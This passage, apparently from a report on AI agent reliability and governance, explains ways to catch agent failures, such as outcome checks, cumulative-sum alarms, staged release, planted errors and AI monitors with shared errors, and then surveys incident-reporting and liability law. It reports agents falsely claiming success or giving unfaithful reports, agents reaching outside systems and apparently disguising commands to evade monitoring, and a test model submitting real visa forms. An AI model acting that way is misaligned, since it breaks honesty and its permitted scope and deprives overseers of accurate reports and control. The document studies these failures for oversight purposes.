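More recent work has helped mainly with the short logs. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) traced the final result back through the messages agents use to hand work to one another. They found the right step in up to 47 per cent of the older logs, but in no more than 23.6 per cent of the long runs. On the older logs, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no better than a small model.

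These scores look less poor when compared with how often people agree. Two annotators marking the same long run chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, so where a failure began is partly a matter of judgement. An operator should therefore stop a faulty agent without waiting for a diagnosis. Knight Capital's staff left their trading software running while they looked for the fault.

### Comparing the report with the outcome

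The most direct way to find a false report is to check whether the promised result exists. Suppose an agent handles refunds. Before it starts, the operator writes down what success requires, such as a payment ledger entry for a certain sum going to a certain card. When the agent reports success, a separate program reads the ledger through an account that the agent cannot alter. If the ledger shows no refund, the program reopens the case and adds one to the day's error count. It repeats the check a few days later, because a bank can still reject the payment.

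Outcome checks help because they detect errors sooner. Agents falsely claimed success in about 6 per cent of all the conversations that Advani studied. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day would give about 62 customers a false assurance each day. If customers took 30 days to notice and complain, about 1,860 cases would build up before the first complaint, whereas a nightly check would find the problem after about 62.

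An outcome check must test whether the intended change took effect. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its repair to a live service as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Checking the version number would have revealed the error, which a health check would have missed.

Some work doesn't produce a ledger that can be checked. If the agent edited a document, a program can still compare simple quantities before and after, such as the number of transactions and their total. This comparison catches a missing line but not a train ticket filed under "food". For a legal memo or a summary, the only thing to check may be the record of which files the agent opened, which is the measure Smyth and colleagues used.

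### Watching for a change in the error rate

An operator that counts errors every day needs a rule for deciding when the count has really risen. A fixed limit on the daily count works badly. If the limit is low, one bad day triggers it, and if it is high, a moderate but lasting rise never does. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better rule in 1954, the *cumulative sum*:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

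Here x is the day's error count and k is an allowance, usually set halfway between the normal count and the count the operator wants to catch. S falls when x is below k, though never below zero, and rises when x is above k, so the excess from successive bad days adds up. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h.

Suppose an agent normally makes 10 errors a day, and after an update on day 4 it makes 30 a day. The operator has set k = 20 and h = 25.

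| Day | Errors (x) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | +10 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | +10 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | +10 | 30 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the third day of the fault. A single day with 40 errors would have raised S only to 20, which is not enough to trigger the alarm. Smaller rises take longer to detect. At 22 errors a day, S grows by 2 a day and the alarm comes on the 13th day. At a steady 18 errors a day, it never comes, although errors have risen by 80 per cent. Lowering k to 15 would catch that rise in nine days but would also cause more false alarms. Errors also tend to arrive in batches and to increase with the workload, so it is safer to count errors per thousand tasks and to choose h by testing it on old records.

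The rule also works for rare events. Austin's school-bus cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week by Waymo's cars in autumn 2025. Nobody was counting them yet, but with a weekly count, k = 0.75 and h = 2, a steady rate of 1.5 would have set off an alarm in the third week of term, about ten weeks before the district wrote to Waymo.

A cumulative sum responds only to errors that somebody has found. If agents report failures as successes and nobody checks outcomes, x stays flat while the real number of errors rises. The rule also detects only changes in the count, so errors from a fault that was there from the first day, like the one in the Patriot's clock, are treated as normal.

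### Releasing a system in stages

Both methods described so far find a fault after it has begun to do harm. A *staged release* limits how much harm the fault can do before it is found. The operator decides which results would stop the release, then gives the new version a small share of the work. If the results are acceptable after a set period, the operator increases that share. If not, the operator returns the work to the old version.

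Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and a new version corrupts one file in every 2,000 tasks. If the operator gives the new version 1 per cent of the tasks for a week, it handles 700 tasks and has a 30 per cent chance of corrupting at least one file. If the operator raises its share to 10 per cent for a second week, it handles 7,000 tasks that week and has a 97 per cent chance of corrupting at least one. Over the two weeks it corrupts about four files on average, compared with 70 if the operator had released it to everyone at the start.

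The calculation assumes that someone notices a corrupted file at once. If customers take a month to notice, both weeks pass without a complaint and the faulty version goes to everyone. Each stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to detect a fault, which is another reason to check outcomes directly. The stages must also include the conditions that trigger the fault. Knight Capital's staged installation did not reveal the fault because no order used the critical flag until the last day.

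An operator can avoid even that limited harm through *shadow running*, in which the old and new systems receive the same input but only the old one acts. A program records what the new system would have done, and people examine the cases where the two disagree. A shadow run of Waymo's August 2025 software might have shown it planning to drive off from a stopped school bus while the old software waited, if someone had picked those cases out from thousands of harmless differences.

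Shadow running suits single decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, but it suits agents less well because each action an agent takes changes what happens next. An agent that cannot send a real email never receives the reply, so after a few steps its task no longer resembles the real one. The comparison also cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make.

### Planting known errors

None of these methods shows how many errors remain undetected. To estimate that number, an operator can plant errors and see how many the monitor catches. Someone other than the monitor's designers hides the errors among ordinary records and keeps a list. The monitor searches the records as usual, and the operator separates the planted errors it found from the real ones.

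Suppose the monitor finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones. Its estimated catch rate is 80 per cent. If it is equally good at finding real errors, there are about 15 in total (12 ÷ 0.8), and about three are still hidden. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 per cent, which puts the total number of real errors between about 14 and 18.

The weak assumption is that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. In the table, the number of real errors found stays at 12, and only the share of real errors that the monitor can catch changes.

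| Share of real errors the monitor catches | Real errors in all | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (same as planted) | 15 | 3 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 40% | 30 | 18 |
| 20% | 60 | 48 |

In all four cases, the operator would see 40 planted errors and 12 real ones, and would report three hidden errors.

Where errors are planted can greatly affect the estimated miss rate. Of the defects that Smyth and colleagues planted, agents reported 83.2 per cent when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8 per cent when they had not. A test with errors only in files that agents usually open would therefore have given a miss rate of about 17 per cent, while the rate in files they usually skip would have been close to 98 per cent.

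Operators can make planted faults more realistic by copying past incidents, varying the difficulty and placing some where nobody expects to look. Planting a few transcripts in every batch of records might have revealed that Anthropic's first search overlooked a whole set of runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal systems. These evaluators could plant the faults, since they did not build the monitors. They would also have to remove the faults afterwards. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 because test data stayed in use after a drill.

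Two reviewers can produce a similar estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15. But this works only if the two search independently. If there are another 15 errors that neither can see, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 15.

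### Which actions need checking in real time

Checking everything an agent does would be expensive, so operators have to choose what to check. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, proposes a way to choose in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person.

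Under the proposal, the need for such monitoring depends mainly on stakes and reversibility. Stakes are high when an agent handles sensitive data, works on someone's health or safety, or can alter critical code, and low when it schedules meetings or summarises text. Payments, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible. A third factor is how much freedom the agent has, such as whether it chooses its own tools or remembers earlier sessions. An agent that makes payments would need a check before each one, but occasional review could be enough for an agent that drafts a meeting schedule.

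Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a similar scale for permissions, in which low-risk actions can go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones need verification through an independent channel.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the operator. Overwriting a file is irreversible unless the operator keeps old versions, and holding payments for a day makes most of them reversible for that day. Reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices the error. If the operator keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices a corrupted ledger for 60, the damage is permanent, even though the action looked reversible when the agent took it. An operator who grades actions by reversibility should therefore also ask how long an error could go unnoticed.

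The Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and warns that a badly calibrated monitor may miss critical failures or overwhelm people with alerts. The supervisor in Uber's test car showed how poorly people watch for rare events even when alarms are few. Its proposal rests on argument and on experience in other safety-critical industries, and no one has yet tested it by comparing operators who follow it with operators who don't.

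### When one model checks another

Because people cannot read everything that agents produce, they increasingly use another AI model as the monitor. Yang and colleagues tested this on their real coding reports by giving GPT-6 Astra each report with the session record and asking it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7 per cent of those that human annotators had found, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. The researchers then built a detector on the same model and directed it to the kinds of discrepancy they had seen before. It caught 87 per cent, and 9 per cent of its alarms were false, so better instructions removed about two-thirds of the misses. Neither detection rate accounts for errors that the annotators overlooked.

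Advani found that AI judges, at least the models of 2024 and 2025, were much worse at catching false successes than a simple classifier based on word counts. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. Advani reports that when each method could flag a tenth of the conversations, the classifier caught 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 per cent.

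That comparison is unfair to the judge. The accuracy figures published with it imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's test cases but about 45 per cent of the judge's. A judge that flagged only a tenth of its cases could therefore have caught at most about 22 per cent of the false successes, even if every flag was correct. A fairer measure is how often a method rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. The classifier did so about 83 per cent of the time and the best judge 64 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifier still did better on this measure, by a smaller margin, but it lost much of its advantage when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

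A monitor is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it watches. Comparing two sensors made the 737 MAX safer because one sensor can break while the other still works. AI models' errors are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised grading models erred in many of the same places as general ones.

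Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much such overlap matters. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models always err together. In one of their tests, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The error rates in this table are invented.

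| Error rate of each model | Correlation (ρ) | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Choosing a monitor from another family lowers the shared errors from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, whereas halving the error rate of both models lowers them to 2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 real models, where mixing families hardly changed the rate of shared errors. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The study used short true-or-false statements, which are very different from an agent's transcript, but Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when one model judges output that another model wrote.

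They also propose a check that needs no answer key. An operator asks both models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly made a shared error. If both answer yes only to the second, they are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error. An outcome check against a payment ledger does not have this gap, because the ledger's entries do not depend on a model's misconceptions.

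Monitors can also read a model's internal activity instead of its words. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), this is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only their text may therefore catch less. Anthropic's interpretability team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

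Gorbett and colleagues tested a simple method of reading models' internals. It reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent because the readings were more accurate, but the errors overlapped as much as before. Lindsey says the urgent work for Anthropic's team includes improving and evaluating monitors of this kind as well as deploying them.

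## Reporting near misses and incidents: from aviation to AI law

An organisation that finds a fault in its own system can repair it, but others with the same fault stay exposed until somebody tells them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude.

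Six weeks before the TWA crash near Dulles, a crew from another airline misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline recognised the problem within weeks. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it told its own pilots about the near miss, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines. TWA's pilots never heard about the latent failure, even though it lay in a procedure shared by every crew flying into Dulles.

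### A reporting system outside the regulator

The FAA wanted to collect reports of near misses and other incidents and share them quickly, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from an American pilots' association, quotes the FAA's explanation that this role would make people less likely to trust the scheme. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

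Anyone may send NASA a report, and most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. They can describe a hazard they saw or a mistake they made, however minor. A NASA analyst with experience in that branch of aviation reads the report and removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it, such as an airport or the FAA, but cannot order anyone to act. NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

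People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Under the regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*, the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for instance from a controller, it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot meets certain conditions. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the pilot must have had no violation on record for five years and must have reported to NASA within ten days. The ten days run from the violation, or from the date when the pilot knew *or should have known* about it, so a pilot can't extend the deadline by avoiding finding out.

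### What the reports can and cannot show

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

NASA credits the system with contributing to a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments, and to the equipment that warns crews of a possible collision. This is NASA's own account, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but other things changed too. At about the time of the TWA crash, for example, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. Railways, hospitals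 and fire services have copied the system, which shows that safety professionals value it but does not measure its effect.

Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens. If reports of an error rise from 50 to 100 a year, the error may have become twice as common, or the share of crews who report it may have risen from 5 to 10 per cent. Mechanics sent only 3 per cent of February's reports, but maintenance may cause a larger or smaller share of the problems.

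The reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists. If each crew that has a near miss reports it with probability q, the chance of at least one report from n near misses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each near miss has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, five will produce at least one report 41 per cent of the time, and twenty will do so 88 per cent of the time. A voluntary system can therefore reveal a hazard that many crews encounter, even if most of them don't report it, but it will probably miss a failure that happens only once before the accident. The report must also include the important details, which the Lion Air captain apparently left out after the 737 MAX near miss.

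### Who must report AI incidents

Reporting duties for AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted any for general-purpose systems. American states have since added their own. The table compares ASRS with the main European and American rules.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
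|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (voluntary) | Anyone, mostly aviation workers | Any hazard or mistake, except accidents and crimes | 10 days, to qualify for a waived penalty | NASA |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
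| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a body such as the police |
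| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amended text of the EU AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 73 in force from 2 August 2026, but in practice no provider has to report under it until the end of 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this delay became law in July 2026. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not issued a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026.

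The high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring program that a company sold in 2026 and never altered could therefore carry a hidden fault for years without coming under Article 73.

Article 55 already applies, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

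No federal statute yet requires AI developers to report incidents. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, after several of its agents had reached outside systems during tests. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The request covered testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from a Democrat and a Republican, would also require incident reports (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*).

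The White House has moved faster but less formally. In October 2026 its new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The day after the appointment, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

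### Rules that wait for harm

Most of these rules require a report only after harm has occurred. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms (DLA Piper, 2025), so a malfunction in a high-risk system that nearly kills someone does not meet it. The US federal crash-reporting rules, which did not cover Waymo's school-bus violations, have a similar threshold.

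California, New York and Illinois list four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this wording to the intrusion at Hugging Face. They thought the agents might have used deception, and that OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit it. They found the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

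Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found that some agents had disguised their commands. That finding strengthens the case for deception but doesn't help establish whether there was a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism is that a company can judge whether conditions like these are met only after an investigation, but a report is meant to start one. Even when an incident is reportable, the report must include little more than a date and a short summary.

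It is also unclear when European law requires a report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. One gap concerns unreleased models, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion was internal. Another gap concerns misbehaviour without measurable harm, such as the OpenAI agents' messages on the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no clear deadline covers such a case. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI sent it.

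An incident at Anthropic seems to fall below all these thresholds. The company asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August 2026, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Nobody was hurt, and according to Hoefer the model did not deceive Anthropic, so the state definitions do not seem to apply. Yet ASRS collects just this kind of event, in which a system did something real that its operator believed was practice.

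OpenAI's request to Congress would go further than existing laws in one respect, by requiring prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, whether or not harm follows. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and probably some of the activity before it. It might not have covered the visa forms, because a model allowed to use the web may have had no control to get around.

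### Failures that nobody has noticed

A lower reporting threshold would bring in more near misses, but only those that somebody has noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all these duties begin when the company knows of the incident. Anthropic took about 210 days to find its incident of January 2026. The authorities would have heard after about 225 days with a 15-day deadline, and after about 213 with a 72-hour deadline. Legislators argue over which deadline to set, but the shorter one would have reduced the total delay by about 5 per cent. A duty to search the records every three months would have cut the time to discovery to 90 days at most, provided that the search covered the right records, which Anthropic's first search did not.

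The state laws require a report once an incident is discovered, but they do not require anyone to search for incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is a little stricter because the reporting period can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of an incident. The law firm Freshfields explains that a deployer who cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, takes over the provider's duties. This helps when the deployer can see the harm, but not when the deployer cannot see the error either, such as when a hiring program wrongly rejects good candidates.

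Two provisions of the EU AI Act do require companies to look for problems. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. Article 72 goes further, requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's life. Article 72 addresses latent failure better than any other provision in these laws, though it would not cover a laboratory's internal tests. Its force also depends on the same postponed definition of high risk and on guidance about monitoring plans, which the Commission has until September 2027 to publish.

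California offers a different partial remedy by also letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. Outsiders have often been the first to notice problems, as they were with the German wiki. But public reports must meet the same definition of an incident, so thousands of strange messages found by a wiki administrator would not qualify.

Legislators could borrow the aviation scheme's wording and start the reporting period when a company knew or should have known of an incident. Companies would object that "should have known" is vague and that hindsight makes every fault look obvious. The law could reduce the vagueness by naming events that count as notice, such as an alert that staff have confirmed or a complaint from an outside organisation. Under that rule, OpenAI's reporting period might have started on 27 June, when on-call staff traced a security alert to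 its agents, rather than on 20 July.

### Confidential reports about AI near misses

All the AI rules in the table require companies to report, whereas ASRS takes reports from individuals, whose employers need not know. That difference matters at least as much as the threshold for harm. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes one of its staff telling *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A neutral body that took reports from individuals might have heard about those incidents. California's law protects certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, but an engineer who has seen only something odd would hesitate to call it catastrophic.

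The benefit would come mostly from pooling reports. Suppose five laboratories share a fault and each averages one near miss a year. A laboratory working alone waits three years on average for its third case, while someone who receives all five sets of reports waits about seven months. Laboratories do share faults. One outside partner built all four of the tests in which Claude entered other organisations' systems, and The Next Web had earlier linked breaches at three laboratories to a single vendor. A misconfigured test environment that several companies use is much like the approach to Dulles, because one user's near miss can warn the others.

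Critics expect a flood of trivial reports. Perrow made the same objection about the roughly 2,000 event reports that nuclear plants filed each year. ASRS handles far more than that, so volume alone does not make a scheme unworkable, but its reports are written by people who have already decided that the event was worth reporting. Software would be less selective. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which NASA's analysts would need 77 years to read at 10,000 a month. An AI scheme would therefore have to limit individual reports to events that a person has looked at, and take automatic alerts only as totals. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and an immediate short notice for the worst.

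They also argue that cost is a weak objection to reporting, because a company has already paid most of it by the time it has the information. This holds for reporting incidents the company already knows about, but not for searching for others. Few developers could afford to search 481 million transcripts, so a duty to search should grow with the number and power of the agents a company runs.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for aviation. A report on how an agent escaped may show an attacker how to repeat the escape, and may also reveal how a company trains its models. NASA protects reporters by removing names, which works because it is hard to identify one pilot among many thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the field would recognise the one whose agents took over a package server. The receiving body would have to keep most of each report confidential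 and publish only the fault and the repair, perhaps after a delay. The published version would lose detail, but it would still be enough to warn other companies to check whether their test environments can reach the internet through a package server.

Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of reporting. Some state laws restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, since the federal government usually leads on threats to national security. A warning that stays in one state agency can't help other laboratories, just as the first airline's memo didn't help TWA.

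Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, but a victim's lawyer might still want the report as evidence that the company knew of a fault. Whether the lawyer could get it would depend partly on courts' powers to order disclosure. The aviation scheme suggests a compromise. It protects people who promptly report unintentional mistakes, but excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version could protect reports of events that harmed nobody and leave victims free to sue when somebody is harmed. Legislators would have to decide whether to protect only the employee who reports or the company as well. Aviation has protected individual reporters for fifty years. The case for protecting companies is weaker, because a company can file reports just to protect itself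 more easily than a pilot can.

### An independent investigator

Confidential reporting systems depend on what people choose to report. Another proposal is a public body that would investigate serious AI failures as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. The NTSB makes recommendations but no rules, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company, as it did over the assumptions behind the 737 MAX. US law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

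AI has no public investigator like aviation's. METR could investigate OpenAI only with the company's permission and within limits the company set. A public investigator could set its own scope, question staff under oath and forbid the company to alter evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act already includes a more limited rule on evidence, which requires a provider to tell the authorities before changing a system in ways that could affect later study of an incident's causes.

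The EU's AI Office has some of an investigator's tools, including the power to demand information and inspect premises. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. But the AI Office also enforces the act, so companies answer its questions under threat of a fine. The FAA recognised in the 1970s that combining investigation with enforcement discourages candour.

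A new body faces two practical objections. People who can interpret an agent's transcripts are scarce and well paid. Models also change so fast that a report that takes 12 to 24 months, as Koopman expects the NTSB's Waymo report to take, might describe software that nobody uses. However, the investigator could publish early findings within weeks, as METR did, and the lessons about who ignored which alert would go out of date more slowly than the software.

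Investigations, like reporting duties, can miss latent failures because they begin only after somebody has noticed a problem. Scheduled audits do not depend on an incident. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a plan for outside safety reviews. In Europe, civil-society groups have complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check them. Audits would have to cover old records as well as models awaiting release. If an auditor had searched Anthropic's test records at the end of April for unexpected internet access, the auditor could have found the earliest of the runs identified in Anthropic's first review nearly three months sooner.

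## Who pays when the harm shows late: the EU's new product liability law and American negligence claims

Audits and incident reports may catch a fault before it hurts anyone. When they don't, courts mostly use one of two rules to decide who bears the loss. Under *negligence*, victims must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. The choice of rule matters a good deal for latent failures, because a company that did not know about a fault can often argue that it was not careless.

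### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products do to people. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched on that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026.

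Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final draft), whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Under the directive's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. It cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning, and it has to allow for users whose concentration lapses. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. That should help later victims of a software fault, since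 every copy shares it.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive withdraws this defence for defects that come from software, an update or a missing safety update, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a product remains in control of it.

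Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. The longer period helps people whose injury is latent, such as a patient who falls ill 15 years after treatment by a faulty machine, but not people hurt by a fault that first causes harm after the ten years are over. If a car sold in January 2027 has a hidden fault that first causes a crash in March 2037, the injured have no claim under the directive, because the ten years ended before they were hurt. An update restarts the ten years only if it changes the product substantially, in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or increases the danger.

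The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy, discrimination and any harm to a company. Much of the harm in recent AI incidents would therefore fall outside it. Hugging Face is a company, a firm's corrupted ledger is professional data, and a hiring program that wrongly rejects people causes them only financial loss.

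In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped some of these victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims outside the product directive still have to prove their case under national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

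### One injury under two laws

Suppose a company sells robot lawnmowers that stop when their cameras detect a person. In April 2027 it sends out an update that makes the cameras worse at recognising people who kneel in low sunlight. People rarely kneel in front of a mower in that light, so no one is hurt until April 2029, when a mower sold in January 2027 badly injures a neighbour who is weeding a flower bed. The mower has overwritten its video and kept only a record of its speed and position.

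In the EU, the neighbour has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. It makes no difference that the mower was safe when sold, because the company's own update introduced the fault. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, such as its tests of the update and complaints from other owners, and to present it in a form she can understand.

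The missing video is a harder problem, because the company has to disclose only evidence that it possesses. If EU or national safety law required the mower to record such video and it could not, the court must presume that the mower was defective. If no law required this, the neighbour can argue that a mower that runs over someone in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned, which creates the same presumption. Or she can argue that the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and then she needs to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the software works. Once the court accepts that there was a defect, it presumes that the defect caused any injury of the kind such a defect typically causes. The company may try to rebut each of these presumptions.

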